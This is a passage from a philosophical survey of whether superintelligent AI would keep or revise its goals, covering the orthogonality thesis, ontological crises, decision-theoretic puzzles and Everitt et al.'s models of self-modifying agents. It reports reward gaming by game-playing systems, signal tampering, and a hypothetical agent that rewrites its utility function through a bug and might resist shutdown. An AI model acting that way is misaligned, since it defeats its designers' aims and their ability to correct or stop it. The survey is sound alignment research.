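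Müller and Cannon consider this possibility under the heading of moral insight without moral motivation. They allow it as an extra assumption, but say that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Dung would presumably answer that the thesis always meant this. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous, and here they seem to confuse lacking moral motivation with lacking any motivation. A paperclip maximizer with no moral motivation is still motivated to make paperclips.

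### An ideal agent that cannot question its reward

The claim that general intelligence unsettles narrow goals is hard to reconcile with AIXI, a mathematical description of an idealized, highly intelligent agent with a fixed goal. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, is computable in principle but needs an impractical amount of computing power.

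In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong points out that these designs work with any reward signal they are given. A reader who discussed the paper with Müller and Cannon online offered AIXItl as a straightforward counterexample. It isn't confined to a narrow part of the world, and its goal doesn't change.

Another reader answered that AIXI is not an example of a system that reasons about goals without losing its own, because it can't reason about goals at all. Müller and Cannon added that their paper makes this point, noting that AIXI has no way to revise its reward function. AIXI's calculation does not evaluate whether the reward is worth having, but AIXI could learn to predict an opponent by working out what the opponent wants, and it could predict what a moral philosopher would write about the opponent's aims. In that sense it does reason about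 goals. If "reasoning about goals" has to mean treating one's own goal as open to replacement, then no agent with a secure goal qualifies, and nobody could produce a counterexample.

Another participant thought AIXItl was the wrong sort of objection. It may refute the claim that *every* wide-ranging intelligence has unstable goals, but not the claim that most of the ones people are likely to build will have them.

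Armstrong's argument uses a system closer to one that someone might build. It connects an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, to a much simpler program whose goal is to make paperclips. The program queries the oracle about each available action and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. The combined system has as wide a frame of reference as anyone could want, but the part that chooses the actions never evaluates whether to make paperclips. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible would have to claim either that nobody could build the oracle or that its answers would stop being usable when a program with this goal queried it.

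Müller and Cannon might say that the combined system isn't generally intelligent because it doesn't reflect. They can use the term that way, but then the system would be dangerous without being generally intelligent, and the singularity claim wouldn't depend on general intelligence in their sense.

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He also tries to show only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, not that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. So even a complete proof of his thesis wouldn't settle what happens to a particular agent's goal as the agent rewrites itself.

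### Where reflection might lead

Even if Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence would revise its goals, it might not revise them in a direction we'd like, and two such machines might not end up with the same goals. Readers raised this objection in several forms, one of which used the example of chess with a child. Two parents may both widen the frame by stepping back from the game, yet reach different conclusions. One may decide that having fun matters more than winning, while the other may decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to crush her.

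Müller and Cannon replied that they believed the results of reflection are not random, and acknowledged that they had no theory of how one judges goals. But a machine whose reflection is not random might still reliably reason its way to something dreadful. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary of a philosophical study, starts from much the same premise as Müller and Cannon but draws a gloomier conclusion, that systems able to develop their own goals may drift away from human norms because of that ability.

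Häggström describes a model, which he credits to Armstrong, in which each possible goal is a point in a space and an agent's revisions form a path through that space. If the orthogonality thesis holds in this setting, most points are possible endpoints. If every intelligent agent discovers and adopts one true morality, there is only one endpoint. There could also be a few, or none, in which case the agent's goal never settles.

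A toy model shows how different these possibilities are. In it, an agent devotes a share g of its effort to the welfare of others and the rest to paperclips, and each round of reflection replaces g with a new value.

- If reflection leaves g as it was, an agent that starts at 0.4 stays at 0.4, and every value is a resting place.
- If reflection moves g halfway to 1, the agent goes from 0.4 to 0.7, then to 0.85, and ends up arbitrarily close to 1. So does any other agent, whatever its starting value.
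- If reflection replaces g with 3g² − 2g³, an agent that starts at 0.6 moves to about 0.65, then 0.72, and on toward 1. One that starts at 0.4 moves to about 0.35, then 0.28, and on toward 0.

Under the last rule, both agents reflect in exactly the same way but become less alike as a result. Häggström suggests that if real machines are like this, the designer's job is to find out which stable end points are good and start the machine somewhere that leads to one of them.

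In his paper, Armstrong doubts that machines would converge on a few goals. He argues that whoever builds a superintelligence will have a goal in mind and will try to stop the machine from departing from it, so convergence would have to happen despite the builders' determined efforts. He adds that if builders fail to instil the goals they want, their mistakes might just as easily make the machines' goals more varied.

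Two more recent works do predict a direction, but they base it on selection and evolution rather than reflection. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that reason alone can't compel a mind to adopt any goal. It claims that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally favour more intelligence, more options and a better model of the world will tend to win out. On this view, the final attractor, if there is one, is the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips. That could be true even if no agent ever changed its goals, because the agents that want paperclips might lose the competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't vary independently in the way the orthogonality thesis assumes, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This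 is plausible for organisms, but values built in at the start, like the needs that a spider's perception serves, are no reason to expect better values later.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström calls the condition that would defeat most of his defence the Moral Realism Tall Order. It has three parts, and he thinks all of them are needed. His *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) already listed moral realism among the possible weaknesses of the theory he defends.

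*Moral realism* is the view that there are objective moral truths, which hold regardless of what anyone thinks. *Moral cognitivism*, as Häggström uses the term, adds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. Philosophers more often use "cognitivism" for the view that moral statements can be true or false, and Dung states Häggström's condition more plainly as the denial of moral scepticism. *Moral internalism*, again in Häggström's version, adds that an intelligent agent who knows the true morality is compelled to act on it.

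If realism is false, the paperclip maximizer has no moral facts to discover, and if cognitivism is false, it might never discover them. If only internalism is false, the machine learns that it is doing wrong but continues anyway. If all three are true, it stops making paperclips, unless morality favours making them.

Häggström warns that the result might not suit us. If the true morality is to maximize pleasure, a machine that adopted it might convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He recalls a compromise that Bostrom once suggested for such a case, in which we would keep the Milky Way and let the rest of the accessible universe be used to maximize pleasure.

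*Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. It also observes that moral agents can break moral laws, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. If so, being a moral agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the first claim needs something like Häggström's strong internalism.

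Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of those working on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

His main objection is that internalism is weaker than Häggström's argument requires. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a necessary link between sincerely judging an action wrong and having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. A stronger motivation can override a minimal one, so a machine might be slightly reluctant to kill everyone and still do it to make paperclips. Many internalists make an even weaker claim, that the link exists only in people who are psychologically normal or practically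 rational.

Even the strongest version doesn't help, Dung argues, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of moral philosophy might publish brilliant work on why lying is wrong, give her students wise advice, and be completely unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say she is only using the words, not really judging that lying is wrong. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a reply that Dung says "is not comforting".

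I think his objection applies to Häggström's cognitivism as much as to his internalism. If a real moral judgment has to motivate whoever makes it, then assuming that any sufficiently intelligent agent can come to know moral truths already assumes that intelligence brings moral motivation, which was the point in dispute.

An engineer could try to avoid the problem by giving the machine the goal of doing whatever is right. *a testable approach to ai value alignment* accepts the orthogonality thesis in general but treats goals like this one, which describe something the agent still has to discover, as a separate case. Such a machine might change its behaviour a great deal as it learned more while keeping the same final goal, and this would not depend on internalism being true.

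### Railton and the learning of ethics

Moral and other abilities might also be linked empirically, whatever "intelligence" means. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. According to Dung, Railton suggests that this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence may depend on each other as they develop, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, removing a machine's ethical sensitivity might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

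Railton claims only that superintelligence and morality might occur together by default, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Kiener reports in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that the lectures dealt mainly with partially intelligent systems already in use, rather than superintelligence.

Dung makes the same reply to Railton as to Müller and Cannon, that being good at moral reasoning doesn't make a machine care about morality. This reply works less well against Railton, whose definition includes responding appropriately as well as noticing. If learning to notice and learning to respond are entangled, a machine that learned one would tend to learn the other, even though ability and motive are distinct.

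Anecdotes about clever people support both sides. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong gives examples on the other side, including the vindictive Newton and the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard. Neither set of examples is a proper sample, and all the people in them had human brains and human upbringings.

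Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much as it can of a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train systems to excel at collecting almost any reward, provided it isn't too rare for the system to learn from. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended, so pursuing a pointless reward didn't stop them from becoming skilful.

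Dung holds that the reward determines the system's final goal, where "goal" means only a pattern in its behaviour. That is reasonable for a system that circles to collect points, but the reward is a written objective, and a trained network may behave differently from what that objective suggests once it leaves the training environment. Dung also leaves open whether designers could use any reward whatsoever to train the broad, real-world competence of a superintelligence. If only some rewards can produce that competence, intelligence does limit which goals a system can have.

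### Taking the conclusion out of the definition

Armstrong would rather say "efficiency" than "intelligence", which he thinks has too many connotations. It sounds plausible to him that all rational beings would share a morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would perform the same task. The connotations are widespread. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI would also be more moral.

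Replacing the word "intelligence" removes the assumption, but it can also settle the question by definition. If intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal, it can't include skill at choosing goals. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is "trivially true" for a machine built around a replaceable utility function, so he spends most of his paper on other designs. Häggström comes closer to settling the question by definition. He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample, then reads "better" as "better for winning at Go". Under those two definitions, no ethical thought could count as a counterexample.

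Müller and Cannon also settle the question by definition, but to reach the opposite conclusion, if "general intelligence" includes being disposed to give up bad goals. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is then a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor, and a machine that turned the planet into paperclips would simply lack general intelligence. If the term includes only the *ability* to reflect, their view avoids this problem, but it no longer follows that the machine would change any of its goals.

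To find out who is right about actual machines, researchers would have to measure separately how well a system solves problems across many domains, how well it reasons about ethics, and what it does with its own goal when it is free to change it. They would have to identify the starting goal beforehand, from the code or the training, so that nobody could redescribe it afterwards.

Müller and Cannon would then have to predict that systems above some level of general ability give up goals like counting sand, and say roughly what those systems would pursue instead. A very capable system that reflected at length and still chose to count sand would be evidence against their view. Häggström would have to accept it as evidence against his view if a system that demonstrably judged its options by the number of paperclips dropped that goal with no threat or bargain to explain the change. Railton's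 hypothesis could be tested differently, by training similar systems with and without ethical sensitivity and seeing whether those without it get worse at tasks unrelated to ethics.

Language models would be awkward subjects for any of these tests because they learn from human writing, much of which takes for granted that people matter more than paperclips. If a model rejected the goal of counting sand, it might have reached that conclusion by reasoning, or it might be repeating what people tend to say. An experimenter could begin to distinguish these explanations by training equally capable models on texts that praise different goals, then checking whether reflection brings the models' goals closer together.

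## Goals whose meaning depends on the agent's picture of the world

A machine can also start pursuing something new without judging its old goal to be poor. Its makers state the goal using concepts such as "paperclip" or "person", and the machine may replace those concepts as it learns. Its frame of reference, meaning the concepts it uses to describe the world, then changes while its written goal stays the same.

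Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would count staples as paperclips, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. He also asks whether objects exactly like the paperclips on our desks would still be paperclips if nobody would ever use them because the machine had turned all the paper and all the people into more of them.

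The goal "maximize paperclips" fits more than one definition of a paperclip. Suppose a machine with this goal can either turn the whole planet into 10²⁷ clip-shaped objects or make 10¹² of them and leave people and paper alone. If the right shape is enough, the first plan is better by a factor of 10¹⁵. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the first plan produces no paperclips, because no paper would be left, and the machine will choose the second.

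Totschnig generalizes from this example, claiming that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. He asks how we would carry out a goal that mentioned aether, phlogiston or vital force, which scientists once believed in. If we followed what its writers meant at the time, nobody could achieve the goal. If we followed what they would have meant had they known what we know, we would have to guess at the wishes of people who never existed. Lawyers have a similar argument about how to read old constitutions.

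But a machine's goal can be precise even when the English word for it is vague. A program that counts paperclips has some test for them, and the test may give a definite answer even for useless ones. Petersen concedes that engineers might specify the alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine had nothing left to interpret, and that we would then still be in serious trouble. Totschnig thinks Petersen needn't have conceded this, because the definition of a metre relies on light, vacuum and the second, whose definitions rely on further terms, and the whole network relies on scientific theories that may be wrong.

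That is true, but the size of the error matters. If a discovery changed the length of a metre in the tenth decimal place, almost every paperclip would still count as a paperclip. The machine's behaviour would change much only if it learned something that made its test for paperclips fail or pick out quite different objects. Totschnig admits that his estimate of how far a machine's understanding would shift is speculative.

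### Carrying a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the clearest attempt to say what an agent should do when its concepts fail. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. The agent has an ontological crisis if it adopts a new model in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it is unclear how it should evaluate anything.

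An engineer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, as AIXI's designer did, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Builders care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it. An engineer could also make the agent keep its old model forever and describe every discovery in the old terms. Its utility function would then always apply, but the agent might become increasingly confused.

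De Blanc instead translates the goal. He works with finite models, each with a fixed list of states that the agent never sees directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a state, and the agent receives a signal. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both have the same actions and signals.

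The translation, φ, takes each state s of the new model and gives a probability for each state r of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into:

U₁(s) = φ(r₁ | s) × U₀(r₁) + φ(r₂ | s) × U₀(r₂) + …

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not exactly undo φ. Start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for a round trip that starts in the old model, and the translations should also preserve predictions about signals. In symbols, he wants

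φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁, A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

for every action x. He measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is 0 for a perfect match. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a search that starts from random translations and makes small improvements until it can find no more. Different runs stopped at different translations, and the table gives the best from ten runs, rounded. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the old third square.

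| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The agent that wanted the third square now goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. Those descriptions refer to different squares in the new corridor, and the agent's old goal doesn't specify which one it wanted.

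De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He offers it to encourage others to work on the problem. The method still shows that an agent can translate a goal from old concepts into new ones by a definite rule, without consulting any higher goal.

### Two translations that fit equally well

The rule doesn't always give one answer. Suppose a robot believes it is in a building with two rooms, north and south, that look exactly alike. It can stay where it is or switch rooms. Being in the north room has utility 10 and being in the south room has utility 0. The robot then learns that it is in a simulation and that its location is a single bit in a computer's memory. "Stay" leaves the bit alone, and "switch" flips it.

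If the robot translates 0 as north and 1 as south, 0 has utility 10 and 1 has utility 0, so the robot tries to keep the bit at 0. With the reverse translation, it tries to keep the bit at 1. Both translations perfectly predict the effects of staying and switching, and both predict the same signals, so each has a total mismatch of 0. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the states' labels, so his procedure favours neither.

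A compromise would translate each value of the bit as half north and half south. Both values would then have utility 5, so the robot would no longer care what the bit is. The procedure rejects this compromise because it fits worse. Each of the two models has two states with two possible actions in each, so there are eight predictions to preserve. All eight are certain, and the compromise makes each one 50/50, which adds one bit of divergence per prediction. The total mismatch is therefore 8 bits instead of 0.

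The robot therefore ends up with one of two opposite goals, depending on where its search happened to start. Two copies with the same original goal and the same evidence could keep undoing each other's changes to the bit indefinitely.

More information could break the tie. If the robot remembers starting in the north room, and the simulation's records show that the bit started at 1, the robot has a reason to translate 1 as north. The procedure ignores such facts, but a better one could use them. Discoveries also often include a translation between the old theory and the new one. A physicist who replaces Newton's theory with Einstein's also learns how to recover Newton's quantities at low speeds.

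Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a translation between two agents' concepts must exist. The agents' models make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different concepts. In each model, the concept accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Under these assumptions, one agent can always work out the value of its own concept from whatever concept the other uses if and only if each observation alone determines that value.

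Temperature meets this condition, at least approximately. Two separate parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can learn it from either part, and once we know it, the details of one part give us no further information about the other. Any concept that accounts for what the two parts share must therefore determine the temperature. So the agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature may be better off than it seemed, provided its quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas. The robot has no such guarantee, because the rooms look so alike that no single observation reveals which one it is in.

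The theorem is about concepts, and an agent could have a perfect translation and not use it. The difficulty also arises for beliefs. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, says that philosophers have a well-developed account of how beliefs should respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how they should change when someone becomes aware of possibilities they had never considered.

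### Petersen's argument that a learned goal would be ethical

An agent that can't settle the meaning of its goal from its models could ask what its makers intended. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would come to do this and might become ethical as a result.

Petersen begins with a dilemma that he names after David Hume. An agent that revises its final goal for a reason seems, like Lindenfors's machine, to have had a different final goal all along, and one that revises it for no reason hasn't learned anything. Yet engineers can't write out every detail of a complex goal in advance, so the agent will have to learn some of them. Petersen's solution is coherence. The agent adjusts its beliefs and goals together until they fit, and any of them can change. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning about a goal but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an agent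 that learns that some material doesn't exist can't coherently keep the goal of making paperclips from it.

The agent's plans must also cohere over time. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who cares about pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she has to work against her later self. He takes this to show that a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners in one project. But software can copy and rebuild itself, so no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants, or its past selves from the people who designed it. So it should make its goal cohere with its designers' goals, and they presumably wanted *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals grew out of other people's in the same way. The agent therefore ends up trying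 to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and even that may be too high. An agent has a practical reason to cooperate with its future selves, because they will carry out or wreck its plans. It may gain nothing by pleasing its designers, who have already done their part. The designers are good evidence of what "paperclip" was supposed to mean, but an agent will use that evidence only if it is still trying to find out what they meant, and not if it already has a definite shape test for paperclips.

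### Whether the agent would think its goal worth pursuing

Totschnig also claims that whether an agent regards a goal as valid depends on its understanding of the world. He considers this the stronger of his arguments because it doesn't rely on a guess about how far the machine's concepts will shift. In his view, a generally intelligent machine would understand that a goal gets its authority from a value or principle it serves, and is moot without one. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

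The values the machine would adopt depend on where values come from, and philosophers disagree about that. Totschnig considers the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution, and its own will as possible sources. On each view, he expects the machine to change its original goal once it finds values in that source. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we can't hope to control a machine that can change its goals.

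Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon also works against Totschnig's claim, since a paperclip maximizer could understand why people regard a goal without a supporting value as moot and still make paperclips. Totschnig could answer that a number in a scoring rule isn't a goal in his sense, because no value supports it. But the number would still determine what the program does. His claim is more plausible for an agent whose choices depend on what it judges to be worthwhile, as people's sometimes do. Whether a general intelligence has to be built that way is an empirical question.

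In a published commentary on Totschnig, Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that can't revise its concept of a paperclip, but she doesn't think this proves that no such machine could exist. She also distinguishes a utility function, which needs a measurable quantity, from a goal in the ordinary sense, which can be abstract. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the system either achieves or doesn't, more like "enough paperclips" than "as many as possible".

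To work out what a "value" might be in a computer, Dennis imagines a hierarchy in which serving humanity sits above making paperclips. When the machine judges that the world has enough paperclips, it makes something else to serve the higher goal. She expects Totschnig to say that this machine isn't fully autonomous, because its top goal never changes. But many people who watched it work would call it autonomous, and she doubts that its autonomy should depend on whether programmers represent its values as numbers or as symbols. She adds that if designers can impose values, a machine could be fully autonomous and still friendly, provided they specify those values accurately.

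Dennis also objects that the finality argument depends on perfect foresight, which no agent has, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that is short of time or avoids risk may not pick the action with the highest expected utility, and Dennis thinks such agents might sometimes change their utility functions on purpose. These cases count against a forecast that intelligent machines will never change their goals, but not against the finality argument's rule, which covers only agents that maximize expected utility as they estimate it.

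### Vassend's puzzle about evidence and desires

In the cases discussed so far, learning changed an agent's goal only by changing what the goal meant or whether it seemed valid. Formal decision theory would also let evidence change an agent's utilities directly, as Müller and Cannon noted when they quoted Vassend. *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (Vassend, 2021) argues that nothing justifies revising beliefs but not desires.

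Suppose a factory program can buy a batch of cheap wire. Good wire would yield 100,000 paperclips, and brittle wire 20,000. Spending the money elsewhere would yield 70,000. The program puts the chance that the wire is good at 50%, so it calculates an expected yield of 60,000 from buying and would spend the money elsewhere. It then tests a sample, which passes. Good wire passes the test 90% of the time and brittle wire 30%, so the chance that the wire is good rises to 75%. The expected yield from buying is now 0.75 × 100,000 + 0.25 × 20,000 = 80,000, so the program buys the wire.

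The program could instead leave the probability at 50% and revise its utilities. The overall chance of a pass was 60%, so the program multiplies the value of every paperclip by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 if the wire is good, and by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 if the wire is brittle. Buying scores 0.5 × 150,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 80,000. Spending the money elsewhere scores 0.5 × 105,000 + 0.5 × 35,000 = 70,000. The program makes the same choice by the same margin, because expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so the program can use the evidence to adjust either one.

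*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates the same difficulty with two donors. A moral argument persuades Autumn that solving AI alignment would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives, and she thinks alignment research has a 0.001% chance of working. April changes her beliefs instead of her morals. Both now value the research at an expected 1 billion lives, so they fund the same things, and nobody can tell from their donations which of them changed her values.

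A questioner could still tell them apart by asking what they believe. Likewise, the program that revised its probabilities would report a 75% chance of good wire, and the one that revised its utilities would report 50%. The match also depends on multiplying the utilities by exactly the right amounts. A test on a piece of wire gives the program no reason to make thumbtacks a goal. The puzzle therefore shows that "evidence changes beliefs, never goals" is partly a convention about where to record the evidence, but not that evidence will lead a machine to a new purpose.

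### Whether the goal has changed

Decision theorists have a version of this dispute about people. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grew up to prefer tax accountancy. The child's fundamental preferences may have changed, or only the child's information about the two jobs. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences do sometimes change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the rival idea that fixed and universal tastes can explain all behaviour. In its simplest model, only the agent's information changes. Another model also lets the agent's prior beliefs change, but both keep fundamental desires fixed.

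Whether a machine's goal has changed often depends on what we call its goal. A paperclip maximizer that comes to count only useful clips stops turning offices into clips, whatever we call the change. Its goal has stayed the same if "goal" means the written instruction, but has changed if it means the outcomes the machine ranks highest. Totschnig chooses to count such reinterpretation as an agent deciding its own goal, though his opponents need not.

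What the machine will do depends on whether it can still apply its old concept. A maximizer with a definite shape test can apply that test to the proposal to count only useful clips. The new rule would lead it to make far fewer clip-shaped objects, so the change is bad by its present standard, and the finality argument predicts that it will refuse. The robot in the simulation can't reason this way, because its old utility function assigns numbers to the north and south rooms but none to a bit in memory. It has no standard for comparing translations until it has chosen one, and after that it will have a reason to keep the one it chose.

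## Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite their objective

The finality argument assumes that an agent judges a proposed new goal by its current one. An engineer building an agent has to write that assumption into a formula, and could easily write a different formula without noticing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes three formulas, which define hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. The hedonistic agent overwrites its goal as soon as it can, the ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, and the realistic agent protects its goal.

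### An agent that chooses its next goal

At each step of the model, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes, sometimes including a reward. The history, h, lists all the actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, and its policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every history. Its utility function, u, scores each step between 0 and 1, based on the history up to that point.

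The agent adds up the scores it expects from all future steps, multiplying each score by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 of a point today. A point at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting each action into two parts. One part affects the world, such as moving a knight in chess, and the other sets the utility function or policy that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current one again. The model lets the agent make almost any rewrite at any time. This overstates what most real machines can do, but a guarantee that holds for an agent with this much access also holds for one with less.

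An agent can make almost any rewrite, but not every one, because it can only pick policies that have names, such as the texts of programs. A policy has to cover every possible history, and histories include the agent's earlier choices of policy, so there are more policies than names.

Changing the policy is nearly equivalent to changing the utility function. For any policy, we can write a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have picked and 0 otherwise. The same construction produced U*, the function that fits whatever a machine does. Here it shows only that an agent that can install any utility function can also give itself any pattern of behaviour.

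Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The program discovers that, because of a bug, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its designers wanted it to play good chess, but whether it types the command depends on how it values the future.

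### Three formulas for valuing the future

Suppose the agent is at step t and considers an action a. Let h′ be the history after that action and the resulting percept, uₜ the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ the one that the action would install. Let π be the policy the agent is planning with and πₜ₊₁ the policy it would actually have after the action. E means the expected value according to the agent's belief. V(h′, π) is the value of carrying on from h′ with policy π, which the agent works out by applying the same formula again. The value Q of the action is then:

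- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on behaving as planned even if it rewrites itself. A realistic agent also scores the whole future with its present function, but predicts that after a rewrite it will follow the new policy. The realistic agent's formula is a step-by-step version of the rule in the finality argument.

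Suppose an agent works in a factory, and its current utility function assigns 1 to each step of work and 0 to each step of idling. It can switch to a new function that assigns 10 to every state of the world. (Dividing all the numbers by 10 would fit them into the model's range without changing the comparisons.) After the switch, its actions would no longer affect its score, so we assume it would idle. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent works during the current step whether or not it switches.

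If an agent leaves its utility function alone, it works forever, and the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic formulas all give this a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. They give different values for rewriting the function. The hedonistic agent counts 10 points at every step, for a total of 100. The ignorant agent expects to keep working after the rewrite and scores that work by its present function, so its total is again 10. The realistic agent foresees that it will idle after the rewrite, so it counts 1 point for the present step and nothing afterwards.

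| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. A hedonistic agent has no better policy than installing a function that gives every situation the highest possible score. They suggest that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and it might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't care whether anyone switched it off. They don't settle which conditions lead to each outcome.

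In "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents", Everitt et al. prove that the value an ignorant agent calculates doesn't depend on which successor it chooses, provided that the available policies ignore past modifications. Such an agent could wreck itself by accident. They expect ignorant agents to come from designers who think of an agent as outside the world it acts on, so that no action can affect the agent itself.

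The hedonistic agent drops its goal without any threat or bargain. A defender of the finality argument could redescribe its goal as scoring highly on whatever utility function it holds at the time. Unlike U*, that description lets anyone who reads the formula predict the rewrite. But it doesn't help the factory's owner, who checked the utility function before switching the agent on and found that it assigned value to work.

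### What the realistic agent's theorem covers

The theorem for realistic agents applies to an agent whose first policy is optimal under the realistic formula. Any policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

The proof starts from a step at which the agent's policy picks the best available action by the original utility function. That action includes choosing a successor. Choosing one that would act badly after some percept lowers the action's expected value, because the agent gives every percept at least a small probability. So the agent picks a successor that will act well after every percept. That successor also chooses a successor, so the same reasoning applies at each later step.

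Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, since the realistic formula just calculates how well they will perform by that measure. The theorem also shows that a realistic agent will make only harmless rewrites, even if it chooses at random among equally good ones.

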